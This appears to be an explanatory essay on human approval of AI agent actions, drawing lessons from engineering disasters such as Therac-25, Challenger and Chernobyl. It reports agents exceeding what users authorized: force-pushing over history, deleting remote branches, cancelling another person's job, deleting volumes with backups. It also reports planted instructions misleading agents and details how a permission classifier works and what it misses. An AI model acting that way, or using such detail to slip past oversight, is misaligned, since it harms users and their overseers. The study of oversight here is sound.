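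*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts with different amounts of information. In one scenario, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the file name sounds harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

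Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
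| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

A recorder produced the log and the statement of the effect without using the agent's account. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The last step from the log to the statement may have made no difference, since the 95% interval for the adjusted change runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Planted instructions had misled the agent in these scenarios, but a reviewer also has to spot the harmful request when the agent makes an honest mistake.

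Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. They had reason to be alert, because half of all requests were bad. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary work, which may be one reason Anthropic's testers did so much worse. Better prompts also take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the median times in the table add up to about 27 minutes for the short description and 55 minutes for the statement of the effect.

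For the cloud deletion, a useful preview would show that the call deletes the volume and its six backups, and that a running service wrote to the volume four minutes ago. The engineer would learn facts that neither she nor the agent knew. Terraform produces such a list, but it did not help at DataTalks.Club, where the owner had left the checking to the agent. A preview also shows only what some system has recorded. It might list the invoice files, but it would not show that an accountant needs them.

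A trial run in a disposable copy can reveal effects that nobody has thought to list, though not those outside the copy.

### Delaying the damage and asking less often

Delayed deletion can help even if nobody foresees the problem. If the provider takes the volume out of use immediately but keeps the data for a week, a program that needs the volume will fail while someone can still restore the volume. If the volume keeps working until the provider erases it, nothing fails until the data are gone. A week is long enough to reveal that a nightly billing job needs the volume, but not that an accountant opens a file on it once a year. A delay doesn't help with payments or messages unless the system also holds them before sending.

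A developer can also cut the number of prompts so that people have time to read the ones that remain. Anthropic reports that sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted area where it can work freely, reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. A rule based on the type of action and its target should determine which actions still need a prompt. If that depends on the agent's opinion of the risk, actions it sincerely but wrongly considers safe will again go ahead without human review.

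Auto mode combines such rules with the classifier. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, and sends most other actions to the classifier. Anthropic built the classifier partly to catch honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a sincere claim that the backup will survive cannot affect its decision. It doesn't receive the tools' outputs either, so if an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up.

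In Anthropic's tests, the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### What only the user can say

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the saved history. No preview or trial run can show whether the user meant to allow that. The best argument for asking the user is that she knows what she wanted, even though she may know little about how the provider stores backups.

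Two other cases that Anthropic adapted from its incident log also depended on what the user meant. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a code project, and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. An approval prompt that named the server and the branches, or the job and its owner, would probably have let the user clarify the request in seconds.

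People do seem to push back when the question is about what they want. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. He and colleagues offer some direct evidence from a task about planning a trip to Japan, in which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The trip was correct 6% of the time when the agent ran automatically, and 23% of the time when participants could check each action. Most participants still missed the mismatch, even though they had the request to compare the itinerary with.

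Sometimes the agent is mistaken about the user. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one of them because the agent asked. When the agent requested approval, several participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or refusing. With that option, the user in the branch example could have answered "only the local ones".

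Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer who gets only a few approval prompts a day has time to check what is on a volume, and ask the accountant about it, before she approves the deletion.

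## Why have engineers vouched for systems that then failed?

Before several technological disasters, competent people sincerely gave assurances that proved false. The inquiries that followed can show how an AI agent might do the same.

### The Therac-25: a safety figure that left out the software

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, killing some of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

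X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does, because a filter absorbs much of the output. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the beam comes on at X-ray strength without the turntable in the X-ray position, nothing weakens it before it reaches the patient. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical devices, called interlocks, that kept the beam off in such cases. On the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these and relied on software instead.

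In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the calculation. The figure apparently covered only faults in the computer's hardware, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for it even as a hardware estimate.

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers told him it could not. The next month, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. The engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the switches that report the turntable's position. They changed the design and told hospitals that their analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders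 of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, that it could not be sure of the cause.

Even if the engineers had calculated the switch's reliability correctly, the machine as a whole could not have become 100,000 times safer unless switch failures had caused almost all of the danger. If they had caused 99% of it, a perfect switch would have made the machine only 100 times safer, because the other 1% would remain. For a 100,000-fold improvement, everything else that could go wrong, including every software fault, would have had to contribute less than one part in 100,000 of the original risk. AECL calculated a risk assuming that its account of the machine was sound, which is the mistake Ord and colleagues warn about.

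In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because AECL had reported such a large improvement. AECL also wrote to the hospital that the injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose that proved fatal, and an AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anyone. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, and four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

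The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with its operator to repeat what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam, and for most of that time it did not register changes to the treatment. If she finished the correction within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam settings stayed at X-ray strength. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster.

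A different fault caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. While an operator set up a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable out of position. Leveson and Turner think a software fault probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well. If so, AECL had calculated the benefit of repairing a switch that had not failed.

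AECL's engineers may have sincerely believed that an overdose was impossible. According to Hager, AECL staff also told him after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no other overexposures. That is harder to excuse, because the company knew about at least the Hamilton accident. But FDA investigators found that AECL had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents, so some of its staff may not have known what others had heard.

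### Challenger: damage treated as a margin of safety

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters because the joint's rubber O-ring seals had failed. NASA had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, titled one chapter of its report "An Accident Rooted in History".

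In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to that report, the physicist Richard Feynman writes that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight. Those at the manufacturer put the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, and those at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300.

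The best evidence on the boosters came from earlier rockets. NASA's range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature designs might fail about 1 time in 50, and that with special care NASA might get the rate somewhat below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

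Officials also found the damage itself reassuring. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that engineers use a safety factor to allow for loads and flaws they cannot predict. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, and the uncracked part is not a safety margin. NASA's engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode at all, and they did not understand why the erosion varied from flight to flight. They had fitted their formula for predicting its depth to data in which actual erosion ranged from half to twice the predicted amount.

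Feynman found the same gradual loosening of standards in the main engines, where cracks had appeared in turbine blades. NASA had originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it would allow in service. It later set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which it had found a crack. The crack could have formed at any time after 1,100 seconds, when the previous inspection had found none. NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

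On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how their position weakened from "a no-go below 53°F" to a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that the launch was unsafe. The burden of proof had therefore fallen on the people who wanted to wait, and a lack of evidence about cold launches counted in favor of going ahead. Thiokol's managers withdrew the company's objection, and NASA launched.

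### Were NASA's managers sincere?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years working through the records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers and engineers had come to share a belief that the joints were an acceptable risk. Each time they found damage, they analyzed it, made a repair or set a limit, and flew again. The shuttle came back, so the damage they had just accepted became the standard for judging the next damage. Her account disputes the story that had been accepted for ten years, that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly overridden the engineers.

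Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, a process in which people inside an organization come to accept what outsiders would see as a clear departure from its standards. It can happen without anyone breaking rules. In her account, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, NASA's "waivers" were part of a formal procedure that insiders considered normal, but the Commission mistook them for reckless exceptions. Vaughan also found that groups told each other little of what they knew, so few people could see the whole pattern.

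Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan replied that "no one was playing" it, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that the shuttle was safe. These claims are compatible, because Feynman was judging whether the evidence supported the belief and Vaughan was explaining why people held it.

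Feynman left open whether the managers were sincere. He thought they might have quoted 1 in 100,000 to keep the government's money coming, or might have believed it because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. Managers and engineers could have shared the belief Vaughan describes even though their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. That belief was that one kind of joint was safe enough to fly, whereas the estimates were for the loss of a shuttle from any cause.

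The evidence for sincerity is therefore stronger for the launch decision than for the published figure. Sincerity does not clear the managers of blame, because they knew that the seals were eroding and that engineers had objected. But it does affect which preventive measures are likely to work. Heavier penalties should deter managers if they act as "amoral calculators", the model that Vaughan criticizes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. Penalties have less effect on people who think they are already acting safely, so she argues that regulators should pay more attention to the setting in which people make decisions.

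### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft already thought safe

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

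The review is mainly known for its criticism of the aircraft's safety case, a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defense company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. They completed it about a year before the accident. According to the summary reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so they treated the work as paperwork.

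In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that officials had signed off the safety case as complete during a slide presentation. The document did not properly address 40% of the risks it listed, including the one that destroyed XV230. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader told the inquest his team had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable". He said it should have received a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

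The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal danger, but the danger was not dealt with and the document still presented the aircraft as safe. A better list of hazards would therefore not have saved XV230. With the Therac-25, by contrast, AECL's analysts had left out the dangerous faults altogether.

Haddon-Cave did not regard all of this as honest error, and blamed cynicism as well as incompetence and complacency. According to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, he found that BAE Systems had given officials and QinetiQ a "misleading impression" of how it had assessed the hot-air pipes. People may have sincerely believed that the Nimrod was safe without being fully candid about how well they had checked.

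A safety case is weak evidence if its authors would have reached the same conclusion about an unsafe aircraft. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that an aircraft is safe, then reads a safety case whose authors conclude that it is. If they would approve every safe aircraft but also 95% of unsafe ones, her confidence should rise only to 90.5%. If they would approve only 10% of unsafe ones, it should rise to about 99%. A longer safety case doesn't change this calculation, although Haddon-Cave found that contractors padded safety cases to justify their invoices.

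Many safety cases use diagrams that put a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top and branch down through the supporting arguments to the evidence. Haddon-Cave warned that people who start from the conclusion may look only for support for it, and that a complicated diagram gives false comfort.

### Past success in conditions that had changed

All three organizations treated earlier success as evidence of safety, but a short run of successes provides little evidence about rare failures. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79% chance of such a record (0.99²⁴). If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The record favored the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights in a row without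 a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100,000. It lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet.

Engineers can learn much more from minor failures than from a count of disasters. Feynman pointed out that if the risk of losing a shuttle were as high as 1 in 100, engineers would expect near failures along the way, and they had seen them in the eroded seals. The Nimrod fleet had a similar history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. But in the years before the accident, the Royal Air Force did not monitor trends in leaks, according to a chapter of the review republished by the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA.

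Past success is also a poor guide when it depended partly on conditions that have since changed. The Therac-25 at Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Its software had contained the editing fault all along, but the fault appeared only when someone corrected an entry within eight seconds. As the operator became more practiced, she typed faster, so an accident became more likely. Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. The Nimrods were aging, and the air force was using them more heavily than before.

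### What the inquiries recommended, and whether it helped

The best evidence that a safeguard worked comes from the Therac-20. Its software contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25's. At a training center in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started using the Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. He found that some of the students' unusual sequences of edits triggered the fault. Leveson and Turner report that the machine's independent circuits kept the beam off each time, so the fault was only a nuisance.

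A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985. Four more patients received overdoses before AECL announced that it would add one. On February 10, 1987, the FDA told AECL that its repair plan must include a hardware interlock for the turntable. Eight days later, an FDA official wrote in an internal memo that even if AECL's latest software repair worked, he was not convinced that the software was free of other dangerous faults. The final plan included both the interlock and a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did, so engineers no longer had to find every fault in the code before they could call the machine safe.

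Other manufacturers may not have learned from this. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 follow-up written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson wrote that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use, and that many engineers still place too much confidence in software.

An independent safety department can lose its influence. After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office outside the shuttle program, as the Commission had recommended. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. *System Effects* recounts that the board investigating Columbia found the same organizational causes behind both accidents. According to a history published by NASA (2006), Vaughan helped persuade the board to give organizational causes as much weight as technical ones,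 so its report does not independently confirm her theory. But the second accident is evidence that the reforms after the first did not last.

The shuttle program's testing of its flight software impressed Feynman. A separate group tested the software as a customer would, with what he called an adversary attitude toward the programmers. The group treated every error found at that stage as very serious and traced its origin. It had found only about six in the program's history. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary after such a good record.

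Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases for the Nimrod and other military aircraft with "risk cases", to show that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted the armed forces to write them without contractors, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also supported a related proposal by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that authors argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and state where work remained. To make that argument, an author has to list the risks and what someone has done about each. Kelly also pointed out that a safety case needs people skilled enough to challenge its assumptions, and that organizations often lack them.

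Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He acknowledged that many of his criticisms were not new. Several years before the Nimrod's safety case, an inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had found that railway companies relied on outside consultants and wrote safety cases to satisfy regulations, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of actual practice.

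Haddon-Cave noted in December 2009 that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The government also created the Military Aviation Authority to oversee safety independently. Defence Equipment & Support, the body that buys and maintains British military equipment, credits the review with far-reaching improvements, but it is describing its own field and gives no measurements. Accidents like the loss of XV230 are so rare that even many years without one would be weak evidence that the new system works.

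## Why have operators believed that a failing system was safe?

Engineers who vouch for a design have to predict how it will behave. Operators at Three Mile Island, on the Deepwater Horizon and at Chernobyl could watch their instruments, but they still misjudged the systems they were running.

### Three Mile Island: a signal taken for a closed valve

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cooled its reactor with water at 500 to 600°F. Water that hot stays liquid only under high pressure, which a tank called the pressurizer maintained (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened*, 1979). A relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far. Early on March 28, 1979, the valve opened as intended but then stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

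A light in the control room showed that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), they did not heed other signs that it was open. One was a high temperature in the pipe leading from the valve, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings there.

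The light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so it wasn't evidence of either. The Kemeny Commission found that the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Some of the agents in the storage tests made the same mistake when they took an accepted transfer request as proof that a file had arrived.

The water level in the pressurizer also misled the operators. They used it to judge how much water the whole system held, which works only if there is no steam elsewhere. Let W be the volume of liquid water in the whole system, V the volume of the system outside the pressurizer, and S the volume of steam in that outside part. The pressurizer then holds

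L = W − (V − S)

As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil. For example, if 10 cubic meters of water escaped and 15 cubic meters of steam formed, the pressurizer would gain 5 cubic meters of water while the system as a whole lost 10.

The operators saw the water level rise and feared that the system would fill completely, leaving no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. So they cut the flow from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

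The two false beliefs supported each other. Operators who believed the valve was closed also believed that no water was escaping through it, so they took the high level to mean there was too much water. They could have worked out from the reactor's pressure and temperature gauges that the water was turning to steam, but no instrument showed this directly, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

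The confusion also affected what people outside the plant heard. On the first day, the company that ran the plant played down the accident despite substantial evidence that it was serious. The Commission found no systematic cover-up and noted that some official sources were themselves confused. That weekend, some federal regulators made the opposite mistake and believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor was about to explode.

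### Deepwater Horizon: explaining away a failed test

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and needed to know whether the cement at the bottom had sealed it. Heavy drilling mud normally holds back the oil and gas in a well. In a negative pressure test, a crew replaces some of the mud with lighter seawater, then releases the pressure at the top. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is probably getting in.

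The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but each time it came back, eventually to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. Someone on the rig explained this as a "bladder effect", in which mud pushed down on a closed rubber seal and squeezed the fluid below. The crew then tested the kill line, another pipe into the same space. Its pressure stayed at zero for 30 minutes and nothing flowed, so they treated the test as passed, although the drill pipe was still at 1,400. BP's lawyers said company officials made this decision at 8 p.m., according to a congressional memo quoted in emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010). Less than two hours later, gas from the well exploded on the rig, killing 11 people.

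The bladder effect could not have explained both readings. The two pipes opened into the same space and were both supposed to be full of seawater, so their pressures should have matched. A seal that squeezed the fluid below it would have raised the pressure in both. A leaking well with a blocked kill line would explain the difference, because the blockage would cut the kill line off from the pressure below. Investigators have suggested that thick fluid clogged the line or that a valve on it was closed.

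An example with invented figures shows how much a conclusion can depend on a reading that someone has explained away. Suppose the crew was 95% sure before the test that the well was sealed, that a sealed well would produce the high drill-pipe reading in one test out of 1,000, and that a blockage would make the kill line read zero in one out of 20 tests of a leaking well. The crew would then put the chance of a leak at about 0.3% if they used only the kill-line reading, and at about 72% if they used both readings.

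The US National Academies found that the crew went ahead even though several repeated tests had indicated that the cement had failed. BP's managers on the rig accepted explanations that were "facially implausible", according to *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary by Bartlit Beck, the law firm of the investigating commission's chief counsel. Less than a week after the blowout, one of those managers wrote to senior engineers, "I believe there is a bladder effect." BP's vice president for drilling replied with a string of question marks. The manager's message suggests that his belief was sincere, although by then he also had a decision to defend.

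ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* reports the commission's finding that no federal regulation specified how to run the test or what counted as passing. The crew could therefore decide what the result meant after seeing it. The commission also found that many decisions that made a blowout more likely saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not". People can sincerely accept a weak explanation because it lets them get on with the job, when they would probably examine it harder if it meant another day's work.

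### Chernobyl: a shutdown button that could raise the power

At 1:23:40 a.m. on April 26, 1986, near the end of a test at Chernobyl's Unit 4, an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. The button sent rods into the reactor to absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Later calculations suggest that the power instead rose to several tens of times its starting level in about five seconds, and the reactor was destroyed.

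Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so it helped the chain reaction by keeping water out of the space left by a raised rod. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom before the absorbing part had gone far into the top, so the chain reaction could speed up in the lower part of the core.

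That night, almost all the rods were fully raised, and they took 18 seconds to insert fully. The reactor's second fault was that, in its state at the time, more steam in the core increased the power, so any rise in power could boil more water and raise the power further.

Engineers had measured the effect of the rods in late 1983, when they started up a similar reactor in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the UN nuclear agency's safety advisers, the chief designer told other plants about the effect and said the design would change. It did not change before the accident, and nobody limited how many rods operators could fully raise. Apparently, many people thought the conditions that would make the effect dangerous would never occur.

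The operators had a rule that the equivalent of at least 15 control rods must remain in the core. They thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and their procedures did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. Engineers later estimated that the number was eight just before the test, but the operators probably didn't know that.

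A Soviet commission could not establish why the engineer pressed the button. It found no reading in the preceding half-minute that required an emergency stop, so he may have been ending the test. Either way, he presumably expected the power to fall. Unlike the crew on the Deepwater Horizon, he had no reading that contradicted this belief, so he would have needed to know how the rods behaved to see that it was wrong.

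The rods may not be the whole explanation. A Soviet institute compared 13 possible causes with the plant's records, and the rod effect was the only one the records did not contradict. But the calculations are very sensitive to their starting assumptions. In one study, a 20% change in the assumed distribution of power determined whether 5 or 40 fuel assemblies reached a critical state. The IAEA's advisers considered the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but warned that the full truth may never be known.

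### How the blame shifted

In August 1986, Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the main cause of the Chernobyl accident was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and repeated much of it in their first report. The Soviet account acknowledged that the reactor's tendency to surge when steam formed had made the accident worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But it did not mention the control rods, although a Soviet reactor expert had blamed them in writing five days after the accident.

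By 1992, the advisers had withdrawn or changed several charges against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade. | There was no such rule, although there should have been. |
| They broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer had authorized it, and it did not affect the accident. |
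| They disabled an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required this at low power, and that shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
| They left too few rods in the core. | They did break this rule, but they did not know why it mattered for safety. |

The advisers still thought that the operators had acted badly. When the operators could not bring the reactor up to the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200. They had also raised the rods so far that an emergency shutdown would have been slow to take effect even without the graphite problem.

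Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer on duty that night, rejected even this share of the blame. After serving four years in prison, he attributed the accident entirely to the reactor's design in *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991). In a reply to the advisers, published by the nuclear industry magazine NEI, he argued that a reactor should not run at all if it explodes under conditions its operators cannot avoid, and that explaining the danger to them does not solve the problem. Dyatlov had his own conduct to defend, but in 1986 Soviet officials also had an interest in blaming the operators.

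### Hindsight and "operator error"

Other investigations of Three Mile Island blamed "operator error", because the operators had reduced the emergency cooling. The Kemeny Commission agreed that this had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but did not accept it as the fundamental cause. An indicator that showed the valve's real position might also have prevented the damage. Both explanations can be true, and choosing between them matters mainly for deciding what to change, because new operators would have the same misleading indicator.

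Another crew had already made the same mistake, which is good evidence of a problem with the instruments or the training rather than with the individuals. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

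An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues about this mistake 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it did not. His memo is especially useful evidence because hindsight could not have influenced it.

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments in the 1970s. Someone who reads about Three Mile Island today knows which of the 100 alarms mattered and that the hot pipe meant an open valve. It is fairer to judge the operators by what those signs would have meant to someone who had often seen a hot pipe without an accident.

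Hindsight can be just as unfair to designers and regulators. After a disaster, people remember the accurate warning and forget the warnings that weren't followed by one. The Kemeny Commission's statement that an accident like this was "eventually inevitable" could reflect hindsight, though the Commission also had a forecast from before the accident. By the risk estimates in a 1974 study, the United States should have expected an accident of this kind within the 400 reactor-years it had already accumulated.

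The Deepwater Horizon crew has less of an excuse on these grounds. They ran the test to find out whether the well was leaking, and when they accepted the result, the gauge still showed a reading that suggested it was. In a court filing, the US Department of Justice (DOJ, 2012) called the test "the epitome of gross negligence". But the department was arguing a case against BP and knew by then that the well had leaked. The lack of agreed criteria explains how the crew could call the test a success, but it does not make the bladder effect a good explanation for the reading.

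### What changed afterward

After Three Mile Island, US regulators required plants to show directly in the control room whether relief valves were open or closed. The EPRI Journal (1980), an electricity industry magazine, described wider changes, from new instruments to faster operator training. A position sensor can fail too, so operators still need a separate sign, such as the temperature of the pipe beyond the valve. Since the misleading light had been added in response to a stuck valve, a plant should also test any replacement for it by holding a valve open during maintenance and checking what the control room shows.

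US rules now require drilling companies to submit their negative pressure test procedures and pass criteria for approval in advance, so a crew can no longer choose the standard after seeing the result. The criteria have to cover conflicting readings, because the Macondo well would have passed a test that required only zero pressure in the kill line.

Engineers changed the Chernobyl-type reactors themselves. Soviet authorities reported that they had added fixed absorbers and used more highly enriched fuel, which weakened the effect of steam on power. They also put a display of the rod margin in the control room and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. Engineers changed the rods to reduce the water below the graphite, and added an emergency system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. These changes make it much more likely that the shutdown button will work as an operator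 expects, even if he knows nothing about graphite.

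## Is an assurance honest if the speaker never checked?

The BP manager who defended the bladder effect after the blowout was probably sincere, but he had accepted a weak explanation for a warning on his gauge. Someone who sincerely gives a false assurance on such weak grounds isn't lying, but "honest mistake" sounds too generous. Philosophers and judges have argued since the nineteenth century about how to treat such people.

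### The shipowner who talked himself into it

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. The owner has heard doubts about its seaworthiness and considers an expensive overhaul. Then he tells himself that the ship has come home from many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

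Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. He grants that the owner was sincere, but says he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him", because he had reached his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then supposes that the ship completes this voyage and many more, and judges the owner just as guilty, because his fault lay in how he came to believe, before the ship left port.

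By this argument, an agent that promises a backup will survive, but hasn't found out where it is stored, is at fault even if the backup survives. An engineer who judges the agent only by results will count that promise as a success.

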